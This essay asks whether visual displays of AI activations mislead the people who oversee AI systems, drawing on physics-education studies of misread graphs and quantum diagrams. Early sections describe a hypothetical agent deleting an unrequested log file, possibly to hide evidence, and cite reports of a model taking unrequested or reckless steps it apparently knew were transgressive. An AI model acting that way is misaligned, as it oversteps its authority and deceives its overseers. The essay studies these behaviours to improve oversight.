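# Do pictures of an AI system's internal states mislead the people who oversee it?

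## What is depicted, who looks at it, and what counts as misleading

AI developers, safety testers and auditors often use pictures of an AI system's internal states to help them judge it. Some are coloured maps laid over a text or photograph, some are images computed to strongly activate one part of a network, and others are pages of examples with a short label on top. Most come from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained systems reach their outputs. Physics teachers have used pictures of invisible things for much longer, and researchers who study physics teaching have found that even an accurate diagram can give students a wrong idea when its most striking feature suggests something it does not mean. The people who oversee AI systems, and who have to act on what they see, could be misled in the same way.

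Suppose an auditor is reviewing a session in which an AI coding agent deleted a log file that nobody had asked it to touch. Below the session's text is a grid of coloured cells, with a column for each word and a row for each small part of the network. The colours run from pale blue to deep red, and one row turns red under the words "clean up before the review". The auditor has to say whether the agent was hiding evidence or tidying a folder, and the client will keep or withdraw the agent based on the answer.

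### What the colours stand for

The agent in this scene runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, which also mix in information from earlier tokens. A layer contains many units, or artificial neurons, and each unit does a small sum. It multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that token. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … produces

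a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is a constant and f is the simple rule. The weights stay the same from one text to the next. The activations change with every token, which is why people turn to them when they want to know what a model was doing at a particular moment.

A model with 50 layers of 4,000 units produces 200,000 activations for a single token and 200 million for a session of 1,000 tokens. Someone reading one activation per second without stopping would need more than six years to finish the session, and would probably learn little. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but that a person cannot read it from the raw numbers. The auditor also has no blueprint to consult, because developers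 design only the training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Training produces the mechanisms inside the network, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand them either.

A depiction is a visual display of a model's internal numbers or of scores computed from them. The designer of the auditor's grid picked a few dozen of 200,000 units, chose whether to show raw activations or a score computed from them, and matched colours to values. Such choices are unavoidable and mostly helpful. Rapp and Kurby (2008), in *The ‘Ins’ and ‘Outs’ of Learning*, a chapter on science teaching, describe graphs and maps as ways of organising data so that people can interpret them more easily than the raw figures. They add that "what you see is what you get" often fails. A photograph of the Chicago skyline shows how it looks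 from one vantage point, and a viewer who forgets the vantage point will misunderstand the city.

### Who looks

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system is safe or sound enough to use, which covers several jobs. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers (roughly, those who make it, probe it for faults and use its output). A builder usually looks at a depiction to decide what to repair, and a breaker to decide whether the model may go into use. A clinician, who is a consumer in this scheme, decides whether to follow the model's output for a particular patient.

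At an AI company, the decision can be whether to release a model. Anthropic uses input from outside testers in its risk ratings and launch decision, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model. Anthropic also gave an AI investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a short passage of English. The investigator searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one group, the model took a consequential step that the user had not requested, while the tool's output indicated that the model represented the user as having approved. The reviewers therefore saw findings about the model's activations only after three automated steps of interpretation.

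Words can suggest as much as colours do. In its June 2026 assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes took reckless actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses showed it to be "aware that these actions are transgressive". A manager who reads this has to work out how far "aware" means what it would mean for a person who knowingly did wrong.

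Demand for such readings is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to the present-day safety work of catching misbehaviour in current models and investigating incidents. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so someone who reads only the text would miss it. Banks have begun to look inside models too. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) introduce two Barclays analysts who have a method for monitoring AI with interpretability tools.

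Independent auditors have the least settled job of all. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. But Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents get an auditor no further than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor with a mass of documents and no standard to follow has good reason to welcome a display that fits on one screen.

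### What counts as misleading

An overseer who looks at a depiction forms a mental model, an inner picture of how something works that the person uses to explain and predict what it does. Ubben and Bitzenbauer (2022), in *Two Cognitive Dimensions of Students’ Mental Models in Science*, define a mental model as a form that codes a function. The form is how a person imagines the thing looks, and the function is how the person thinks it works. A student may picture an electron as a small ball and expect it to travel along a path, as a ball would. Ubben and Bitzenbauer treat trust in the form and trust in the function separately, because a student can also use the ball as a convenient sketch without believing that electrons look like that.

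For the auditor, the form might be a strip of cells that glows at certain moments, and the function might be the rule that the agent is concealing something whenever the strip glows. A wrong form need not do any harm, since people can imagine a network's layers as a pile of glass sheets and still forecast its behaviour correctly. But a wrong function leads to wrong forecasts, and overseers act on forecasts. If the strip glows after any mention of a deadline, the auditor will reject an honest agent that was working to a deadline and approve a dishonest one that was not. This is also why Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

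An overseer can form a wrong mental model in different ways, and three questions help distinguish them. Does the picture match the computation? Does the picture's appearance suggest a meaning it does not have? Has anyone shown that readers believed that meaning and acted on it?

Interpretability researchers call this match faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible when people find it convincing. They warn of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They argue that people cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An experiment can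 at least test faithfulness. If a heat map marks certain words as decisive, a tester can delete those words and see whether the decision changes.

An explanation can help people work better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that colours random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this map because coloured punctuation would make them suspicious, but the colours would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever match perfectly, since an approximation always loses something, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. A depiction is therefore unfaithful to the degree that it fails to match the computation it is meant to show.

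A misreading is a different fault. The reader takes a depiction, faithful or not, to mean something other than what it encodes. The auditor's grid can produce one without containing a single error. Suppose the software stretches every row over the whole range of colours, so that a cell's place on the scale from pale blue (0) to deep red (1) is

c = (a − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where a is the activation, and "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes of that row. One unit has activations of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on three tokens. Another has 1, 5 and 9. Both rows come out as 0, 0.5 and 1, and they look identical. The legend states the rule and the extremes stand at the end of each row, so a patient reader could recover every number. The grid is perfectly faithful. But an auditor who takes deep red to mean "very active" has misread the first row, where the unit hardly responded to anything.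 An auditor who takes red to mean "danger" has made another mistake: under this rule every row whose values vary has a red cell somewhere, including the row of a unit that responds only to full stops.

An unfaithful depiction needs a better method of computing what it shows, while a different colour scale might be enough to correct the auditor's misreading. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) draws a similar distinction between evidence and interpretation, in which evidence has no inherent meaning and an interpretation must supply one.

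People do misread correct displays. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with every word coloured at a random strength, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was "to the model". There was no real model, because the study tested only how people interpret the colours. The ratings followed the colours, but they also shifted with things that should have made no difference, such as word length, which affects the size of the coloured area. When the researchers showed the scores as bar charts instead, the effect of word length disappeared, which is good evidence that the look of the heat map had caused it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the colouring of the words on either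 side also changes how important a word seems. Both experiments measured only what people believed, and participants made no decisions based on those beliefs.

Some cases are hard to assign to either fault. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because nothing else reaches the predictor. But the selector could work out the answer itself and pass it on as a code, for example by highlighting the start of a film review for "positive" and the end for "negative". A reader would then take the highlighted words as reasons for the decision when only their position mattered. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the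 system's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words. For one system and a set of film reviews, it scored 69, where chance would give 50. This shows that the pattern contained information about the decision, though, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the predictor used it. The highlights accurately show what the predictor received, but they can still give a reader a false account of how the system decided.

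Physics education research studies how the look of a picture affects what students believe. A student may take a hill on a speed graph for a real hill even when the graph is correct. Most technical criticism of interpretability tools is instead about whether the picture matches the system's internal states. Sharkey and colleagues report that single units tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, so a row of the auditor's grid may have no single meaning. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, are one attempt to fix this. If they succeed, the rows will mean more, but the colour scale will be as easy to misread as before. Likewise, experiments on students cannot show that a tool for looking inside a language model is unfaithful.

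Very few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 used terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7 per cent of the total. The keyword search will have missed some, but even if it missed nine in ten, the share would be only 7 per cent. Many of the 128 did little more than ask participants whether they found the explanation explainable, which does not test whether they understood it correctly. Many also tested tools meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists on college students, and some of those that did recruit specialists had only two or three.

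## Students who read motion graphs and wave diagrams literally

Physics education researchers routinely give students a correct picture, ask what it means and study the wrong answers. Explainable AI research mostly lacks this kind of testing. A familiar example is a graph of a cyclist's speed over time. The line rises and then falls, which means the cyclist sped up and then slowed down, but some middle-school students say that the cyclist rode over a hill. A cyclist on a real hill would probably slow down on the way up, which is close to the opposite of what the graph shows.

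### The feature that draws the eye

The physicist Elby, in *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism*, traces the hill mistake to two things that happen in quick succession. First, one feature of the picture, which Elby calls the compelling visual attribute, catches the student's attention. Edges and corners are good candidates because the visual system detects them before the signal reaches the visual cortex, and researchers could check this by tracking people's eyes in the first few tenths of a second. The viewer's situation also matters, so the hump on the graph will probably stand out more to a student who has just read a story about cycling over a hill.

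The feature then triggers a habit that Elby calls "what you see is what you get". Its rule is that x means x, so a hill in a graph is read as a real hill. People apply the rule quickly and without noticing. We take the largest figures in a child's drawing of the family to be the adults. Someone who sees blue in a colour-processed image of Jupiter may wrongly conclude that the planet has a blue atmosphere.

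Elby's central claim is that the habit of reading pictures literally applies mainly to the most compelling feature and much less to the rest. On a map that shows California in green and the Pacific in blue, the line between the colours stands out most, and everyone takes it for a real boundary. Yet even young children do not conclude that California is solid green. They can read one part of a picture literally and another part as a convention without noticing that they have switched.

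A literal reading is usually right for the features of a picture that stand out most, so each new picture tends to strengthen the habit of reading literally. Children do learn exceptions, such as the word "cat", which looks nothing like a cat, and the colours of a relief map, which stand for heights. Elby adds that people who make pictures have some reason to drop the ones that fool readers. He presents all this as a speculative account of how the habit develops, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

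Reading a picture literally can be right about one feature and wrong about another. In one of Elby's examples, high school students searched a digital image of a galaxy for a supernova, an exploding star. A small bright spot stood out on the screen, and it really was a small bright object in space. The edge of the galaxy looked just as real, but the software turned every pixel below a chosen brightness black, so changing that setting made the galaxy look larger or smaller.

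### Stable beliefs or passing readings

Many researchers have explained such mistakes as misconceptions, stable wrong ideas that students bring to class and that, in these researchers' view, teaching has to confront and replace. A standard example is "motion requires force." A student who believes this will say that a desk sliding across the floor at constant speed must have a net forward force acting on it. But some of the same students say that a ball thrown in outer space will drift forever. Defenders of the misconceptions view can reply that two ideas are competing, or that the student is partway from the old idea to the new one.

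Elby prefers an explanation built from smaller pieces of knowledge. People know that some effects need a continuing cause, as a light bulb needs a supply of energy, and that others outlast their cause, as a bell goes on ringing after the hammer strikes. Neither idea is wrong. Students think of the first when they consider the desk and the second when they consider the ball, so what looks like a fixed belief about force may be something they assembled on the spot.

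The two accounts often predict the same thing. A flat line on a graph of velocity against time means that a car is moving steadily, but beginners sometimes say that the car is standing still. On the misconceptions view, they are treating the velocity graph as a position graph. On Elby's view, the flat line suggests stillness. A student who is thinking about the car concludes that it is parked, but one who is thinking about the speedometer concludes that the needle is still, which is correct. Under either account, a student can get the question wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday. Elby also tries to predict when each will happen, which makes his account testable.

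His test case is a graph of speed against time for two cars that start side by side. Car A starts fast and slows down, car B starts slowly and speeds up, and their lines cross at time T₁. Suppose A drops steadily from 20 to 10 metres per second over 10 seconds, while B rises from 0 to 10. The distance each car covers is its average speed multiplied by the time:

- car A: 15 × 10 = 150 metres
- car B: 5 × 10 = 50 metres

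At the crossing the cars have the same speed, and A is 100 metres ahead.

A literal reader could make two mistakes here. One line slopes down and the other slopes up, so the cars might seem to travel in opposite directions. The lines cross, so the cars might seem to meet. On the misconceptions view, a student who takes the graph for a position graph should make both mistakes, and one who has got over that misconception should make neither. Students in between may make only one, but that view doesn't predict which will be more common. Elby would expect more students to think the cars meet, because the crossing is probably the most striking feature of an otherwise bare graph.

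Elby tried this out twice. In a summer class of nine students, one answered both questions correctly and two got both wrong. The other six knew which way the cars were going but said that they met at T₁. If single mistakes fell at random like coin tosses, all six would land on the crossing with a probability of 1 in 64, or about 0.016. The second trial used a homework problem at a high school in Virginia, where 67 students gave answers clear enough to classify:

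| Answers | Students |
|---|---|
| Both questions right | 49 |
| Both questions wrong | 9 |
| Only the crossing wrong | 7 |
| Only the direction wrong | 2 |

Coin tosses would split at least seven to two in the predicted direction about 9 times in 100, so the result isn't significant by the usual standard of 5 in 100.

The samples are tiny, and Elby presents both trials as pilots. The argument rests on the 15 students who made exactly one mistake, 13 of whom made it about the crossing. Elby did not track anyone's eyes to confirm that the crossing stood out most. The summer exam's crossing question was also harder than the others, because students could say which car was ahead only if they knew that the area under a speed graph gives distance. The homework problem mostly avoids this weakness, since it asked only what the intersection meant, and "they have the same speed" was a sufficient answer.

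The nine homework students who got both questions wrong seem to have a stable misconception. Elby answers that a student who has already said the cars meet may try to keep later answers consistent with that. This is plausible, but it makes his account harder to refute, because it can now explain consistent mistakes as well as inconsistent ones.

In one interview, two high school students, whom Elby calls L and H, were trying to determine whether a crater wall on the Moon was taller than a mountain peak. Their software could graph brightness along any line across the Moon's image. H wondered whether the graph was related to height. L explained, correctly and more than once, that it showed light intensity, and figured out how to measure the shadows' lengths with it. A few minutes later, the graph was on the screen, with a wide, deep dip where a shadow fell. L said that "the counts are lower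 where it's lower down I guess", as if the dip were a valley on the Moon. Then L looked at a higher part of the curve and corrected the mistake, saying, "Oh, but that's light intensity."

L had just used the right idea to plan the measurement, but the deep dip seems to have distracted L from it for a moment. Elby considers the objection that L saw a peak or valley because L was looking for one. He accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but points out that the misreading would still depend on the situation, in this case the student's goal. This is only one short exchange, though, and a defender of the misconceptions view could call it a random lapse.

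### What happens when the picture changes

Larger experiments have varied the picture and compared what students learned. Podolefsky (2008), in *Analogical Scaffolding*, a doctoral thesis that draws on work published with Noah Finkelstein, taught electromagnetic waves to 151 college students. The usual diagram of such a wave is a sine curve, and it invites a literal reading. In the simplest case, a plane wave, the electric field at time t is

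E = E₀ sin(kx − ωt),

where x is the distance along the direction of travel, E₀ is the greatest strength of the field, and k and ω fix the wavelength and frequency. Height above or below the line of travel does not appear in the formula. Two points with the same x have the same field, however far apart they are on the page. The height of the curve stands for the strength of the field, and a point on the crest is not higher up in space than a point in the trough.

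All the students worked through a tutorial, worded almost identically for each group, that went from waves on a string to sound waves and then to electromagnetic waves. One group saw only sine curves, another saw more concrete drawings, such as air particles bunched together and spread apart, and the third saw both side by side. Everyone took the same test before and after the tutorial, ranking the field at four points drawn at different heights but with the same x. Beforehand, fewer than 10 per cent of each group correctly answered that the field was equal at all four. Afterwards, 24 per cent of the group with only curves answered correctly, compared with 55 per cent of the group with concrete drawings and just over 70 per cent of the group with both.

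Students explained their wrong answers by reading the diagrams literally. One student's explanation was "Ranked in order from top of peak to bottom", and others thought that the field was stronger closer to the drawn curve. More than a fifth of the curves-only group gave the ranking that fits this second idea, compared with fewer than 5 per cent in each of the other groups. The tutorial may have encouraged literal reading. For a wave on a string, the sine curve is the shape of the string, so "up means up" is correct. Students who saw the same curve again for sound and light had good reason to keep reading it that way.

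The advantage lasted at least two weeks. On a later online question, both groups that had seen concrete drawings still beat the curves-only group, although everyone had attended the same lectures in between. The pattern did not differ significantly with course grades, so stronger students also did worse with only curves. The drawings did not help on a second test question, about the signal averaged over time, which fewer than 18 per cent of any group answered correctly.

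Pictures can also change an answer within minutes. Podolefsky gave 353 students in another course a short quiz on sound. The first question asked them to choose an analogy for a sound wave, and the picture beside it varied between groups. Students who saw a sine curve were more likely than the rest to choose a wave on a string or a wave passing through a crowd, which both involve up-and-down motion. Those who saw air particles chose a slinky more often. A slinky is a long, loose spring whose coils can move back and forth as air does. It was still the most popular choice in every group, so the picture was one influence among several.

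The next question on the quiz showed an identical sine curve to two of the groups, one that had just seen a curve alone and one that had just seen a curve next to air particles. The students who had seen the particles were about twice as likely to answer correctly. The groups should have done equally well if wrong answers came from stable beliefs, or if students merely read the picture in front of them literally, because the picture was the same. Apparently the students had learned from the pairing that the curve stood for something spread through space, and they applied that to a curve shown alone. Elby's habit therefore explains only part of what readers do, since the pictures they have seen before also affect how they read the next one.

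On the last question, which had no picture, the differences between the groups had mostly disappeared. Answers followed the analogy each student had chosen. Among students who had seen only the curve, 51 per cent of those who chose the string or the crowd said air particles move up and down in a sound wave, compared with 10 per cent of those who chose analogies with sideways motion.

A sceptic could object that a drawing of air particles contains information that a sine curve lacks, so that the students with drawings had simply been told more. Chen and Gladding (2014), in *How to make a good animation*, dealt with this by comparing three versions of one tutorial that differed only in visual design. Their subject was electric potential difference, or voltage, which accumulates along a path. For two points A and B on a line leading away from a positive charge, with A nearer,

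V_A − V_B = ∫ E dr, taken from A to B.

In words, you cut the path into small steps, multiply the field by the length of each step, and add up the results. Students often skip the adding and subtract two standard values, kQ/a − kQ/b, where Q is the charge, k is a constant, and a and b are the distances of A and B from it. This fails if a thick metal shell lies between the points. The field inside the metal is zero, so that stretch of the path contributes nothing, and for a neutral shell with inner radius r₁ and outer radius r₂ the answer is

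V_A − V_B = kQ(1/a − 1/r₁) + kQ(1/r₂ − 1/b).

Chen (2012), in *Picturing the Physics Behind Equations and Graphs*, attributes some of the trouble to the usual drawing. An arrow of constant width runs between two nearly identical dots that mark the points, so nothing in the drawing looks like a difference or like something building up. In the redesigned animation, rings appear one after another along the path, and their thickness and colour change with each step. A third version showed identical rings in the same places all at once, which gave students the same spatial information without the look of accumulation. The narration was nearly identical across versions and never explained what the colour or thickness meant.

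Chen recruited 61 students who had covered the topic months earlier, and analysed the 54 whose scores on a preliminary test were low. They watched the tutorial in two short parts and answered questions after each. The average scores, as one of two graders marked them, were:

| Version | Students | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drawing | 18 | 29% | 43% |
| Rings that build up | 20 | 46% | 67% |
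| Identical rings | 16 | 36% | 47% |

The groups' scores showed no statistically significant differences on the first part, but the differences on the second part were significant and large. Students who saw the rings build up scored 1.17 standard deviations above those who saw the usual drawing and 0.79 above those who saw identical rings. With the other grader's marks, the gaps were 1.24 and 0.59. Because the identical rings helped so little, the benefit seems to have come from how the animation looked and not from any added information. Reading the picture literally helped these students, since a ring that visibly grew suggested a quantity that grew.

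The groups were small, and the students with the usual drawing had somewhat lower marks on other exams in the course. To check whether the lower marks explained the result, Chen removed the strongest students from the other two groups until the average exam marks matched. The gap remained on two of the four questions in the second part.

People can be quite satisfied with a picture that teaches them much less than another would. Students who had the usual drawing rated the quality of the tutorial's second part 8.6 out of 10, and those who had the redesigned animation rated it 8.5, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

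Textbook astronomy is a harder case because the evidence is mixed. The Earth's orbit is almost a circle, but many textbooks draw it at a slant, so it looks like a long ellipse. Readers can easily conclude that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun. The seasons are actually caused by the tilt of the Earth's axis, which changes the angle of the sunlight over the year. In *Developing the use of visual representations to explain basic astronomy phenomena*, Galano, Colantonio and colleagues (2018) gave 68 Italian students aged 13 and 14 either a textbook passage with its usual images, the same passage without images, or a booklet with redesigned images that included a circular orbit.

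Before the reading, about 80 per cent of the students in each group drew an explanation of the seasons based on the Earth's distance from the Sun. Afterwards, 58 per cent of those with textbook images still did, compared with 42 per cent of those with no images and 9 per cent of those with redesigned images. The textbook images may have been worse than no images, but each group had little more than 20 students, so the gap between 58 and 42 per cent could be due to chance.

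Unlike their drawings, the students' written explanations did not differ significantly among the three groups, and many who had drawn a stretched orbit wrote about the tilt or the slanting rays. Galano and colleagues conclude that a student can draw the seasons in terms of distance and explain them in terms of tilt. They also discuss an earlier study of 652 ninth-grade students, which found that stretched orbits did not lead students to explain the seasons by distance. That study was flawed because only its stretched orbits came with a tilted axis, which could have prompted the right answer, but it was nearly ten times as large as theirs.

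Students asked to draw the seasons straight after reading about them may just copy the picture from the page, so a copied ellipse is weak evidence of a wrong belief. In Ubben and Bitzenbauer's terms for mental models, the redesigned images may have changed the form of the students' models more than the function. But students with the redesigned images also scored higher than the textbook group on a questionnaire about the seasons, which they could not answer by copying. However, their booklet also had new captions explaining the symbols and viewpoints, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

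The controlled comparisons are good evidence that a picture's design changes what students learn from it, even when the words stay almost the same. Elby's more specific claim, that misreadings cluster around the most striking feature, has much less support. If a misreading can appear or disappear depending on the question, the goal or the previous picture, a single check of a reader's understanding is not enough. L could have passed a test on the meaning of the graph's axes minutes before mistaking a shadow for a valley. L also had an image of the Moon to compare with the graph, whereas students who learn about atoms from diagrams have no such image.

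## Pictures of atoms, photons and qubits in quantum teaching

No photograph shows what a photon, the smallest portion of light, looks like as it travels from a lamp to a detector. Nothing in everyday life behaves like one, so anyone who draws a photon has to borrow the shape of something else. Physics teachers still draw photons and atoms because many of their students cannot yet follow the mathematics. Like the overseers of an AI system, these students have to build a mental model of something they will never see.

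### Why no everyday picture fits

The interferometer, a common piece of teaching equipment, shows what is wrong with the obvious picture of a photon as a small ball. In it, a half-silvered mirror called a beam splitter divides a beam of light between two routes, and a second beam splitter brings the routes together in front of two detectors. Physicists can send photons through it one at a time.

A ball would take one route or the other at random, and at the second beam splitter it would again go either way. That makes four equally likely histories, two of which end at each detector, so each detector would register a photon with probability

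1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

With routes of equal length, one detector in fact registers every photon and the other registers none. To predict this, physicists give each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative (and in general is a complex number). They add the amplitudes first and square the total afterwards. Here each amplitude has size 1/2:

- first detector: (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1
- second detector: (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0

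If someone blocks one route, the photons that still get through divide evenly between the detectors. Some therefore reach a detector that received none while both routes were open, which would not happen if photons were balls. A wave travelling along both routes would explain the pattern, but it would also deliver a little energy to several places at once, and a single photon only ever sets off one detector.

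Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Some give particles definite paths, but they add a wave that steers each particle along a path no ordinary ball would follow. Qerimi, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the mechanisms of qubit representations and introducing a new category system*, quote the education researcher Stadermann, who wrote that for quantum phenomena "we cannot find a consistent visualisation".

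Students usually meet quantum physics after years of classical physics, which deals with things like balls, planets and water waves. A classical mental model treats a quantum object as one of these. Ubben and Bitzenbauer collect examples from earlier research, such as picturing a photon as a billiard ball that carries energy and momentum, or as a small sphere that travels along a wavy line. The wavy line may come from reading the textbook's sine curve literally.

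People make a similar mistake about spin, the property that makes an electron act like a tiny magnet. Qerimi and colleagues cite a study in which most participants took spin for a particle's rotation about its own axis. If an electron were a spinning ball with its axis in a random direction, measuring its rotation along the vertical could give any value between two extremes. Experimenters instead get one of only two values, whichever direction they measure along.

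Graphs can mislead in the same way. The wavefunction ψ(x) gives the amplitude for finding a particle at position x, and |ψ(x)|² gives the probability per unit of length. Textbooks often draw ψ(x) on top of an energy diagram, where height does mean energy. When the particle meets an energy barrier too high for a classical ball to cross, the curve shrinks inside the barrier and continues at a lower height on the far side. A student who reads height as energy will conclude that the particle loses energy on the way through. But a particle that gets through has as much energy as before, and the lower curve means only that particles seldom get through. The studies of photons and qubits below did not test for this mistake, so they don't show how common it is.

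### Trusting the form and trusting the function

Ubben and Heusler surveyed 3,108 people about the atom, in a study that Ubben and Bitzenbauer later built on. Participants rated fifteen statements on a four-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. One statement was that electrons move along set trajectories at high speed around the core, and another was that nobody can ever determine an electron's movement exactly.

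The answers fell into two groups, which Ubben and Heusler took to reflect trust in a mental model's form and trust in its function. They called these two dimensions "fidelity of gestalt" and "functional fidelity". Combining high and low values gives four types, which Ubben and Bitzenbauer illustrate with photons:

| Type | Trust in the form | Trust in the function | A typical student's idea of a photon |
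|---|---|---|---|
| Non-developed | low | low | none, because the word is unfamiliar |
| Architectural | high | low | a billiard ball with energy and momentum |
| Dual | high | high | an abstract portion of energy, but a small particle when explaining an experiment |
| Functional | low | high | an abstract portion of energy throughout |

The dual type is the hardest to detect. Such a student can give the correct abstract description in an exam and still rely on the ball picture in the laboratory. Student L similarly knew that a graph showed brightness but still read a dip in it as low ground.

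Ubben and Bitzenbauer then asked whether the same two dimensions appear when people think about photons. Their 170 participants were German pupils aged 16 to 18 who had taken an introductory quantum course. They rated ten statements, mostly about photons in an interferometer, including these four (shortened here):

| Statement | Agree | Undecided | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photon takes a specific path, even if I cannot determine it | 41% | 23% | 36% |
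| The photon follows a specific path, whether or not I observe it | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| The photon's current position is indeterminate in principle | 77% | 13% | 9% |
| With enough knowledge, one could predict whether a photon passes through a beam splitter | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The first two statements mean nearly the same thing, yet 41 per cent agreed with one and 27 per cent with the other. If the same pupils rated the first and third statements, at least 18 per cent must have agreed with both, even though a photon with no definite position can hardly be on a specific path. Either these pupils had learned the phrase "indeterminate in principle" while still picturing the photon as a ball, or they constructed their answers on the spot, as Elby would expect.

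Both surveys rely on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out which answers go together. If pupils who agree with one statement tend to agree with another, the researchers suppose that both answers depend partly on something they cannot observe directly, which they call a factor. In symbols, a pupil's answer to statement j is

answerⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + eⱼ,

where F₁ and F₂ are the pupil's positions on two factors, the loadings λ show how closely the statement goes with each factor, and eⱼ stands for everything else. In the photon study, the statement about a path "whether or not I observe it" had a loading of 0.72 on one factor and −0.04 on the other. For "indeterminate in principle" the loadings were 0.04 and 0.70. The two factors together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers, so more than half of it came from something else.

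A computer calculates the loadings, but researchers must decide what each factor means. Ubben and Bitzenbauer read the first as trust in the form, because pupils probably picture a path as a line. However, two of the four statements in that group are about whether anyone could know beforehand if a photon will pass through a beam splitter or bounce off it, and they mention no path or shape. A sceptic could just as well call the factor belief in determinism, the view that the outcome is fixed in advance. Ubben and Bitzenbauer reply that pupils who think the outcome is predictable are likely to imagine a definite path. They also acknowledge that the statements were not written to measure their two dimensions.

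The photon study cannot show that the two kinds of trust are independent either, because its method of calculation keeps the factors uncorrelated. Witteborn, Veith and Ubben (2026) allowed the factors to correlate in *General model understanding in physics education*. They also wrote new statements to separate form from function, for example that a model should exactly replicate the real thing's appearance, or that it should exactly replicate the real thing's function. The statements were about scientific models in general, and 231 pupils in grades 7 to 10 at one German school rated them.

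Two factors fitted the answers clearly better than one, but the correlation between them was 0.74, so the two kinds of trust shared about 55 per cent of their variation. Witteborn and colleagues classed 45 per cent of the pupils as dual, 25 per cent as non-developed, 22 per cent as functional and only 8 per cent as architectural. They attribute the high correlation to the large number of dual pupils, but this nearly restates the result, because a group with high scores on both scales is part of what the correlation measures. A simpler reading is that many pupils do not separate how a model looks from how well it works.

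None of the three surveys compared people who had seen different pictures, so none can show what caused these beliefs. A pupil might have got the idea of a ball on a path from a diagram, a teacher's choice of words or years of classical mechanics, and the correlations could look the same in each case. Witteborn and colleagues acknowledge that their own data cannot show cause. Ubben and Bitzenbauer suggest that the two dimensions may be "hardwired" in the different specialisations of the brain's hemispheres, but they measured only answers to a questionnaire.

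### Experts predict which diagrams will mislead

Much of the recent work on quantum pictures concerns the qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. A photon in an interferometer can serve as one, with the left-hand route as 0 and the right-hand route as 1. Its general state is

|ψ⟩ = a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1,

and a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|².

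The usual diagram is the Bloch sphere, a globe with an arrow from its centre to its surface. An arrow to the north pole means 0 and an arrow to the south pole means 1. For an arrow at an angle θ from the north pole,

P(0) = (1 + cos θ)/2,

so any arrow to the equator means even odds. The arrow's longitude shows the phase, which determines how the amplitudes add up when the two routes meet. For a single qubit in a state like this one, the diagram is completely faithful, because it contains everything that a measurement could reveal. But the photon is not shaped like a globe, and in this example an arrow that points up means that the photon is on the left.

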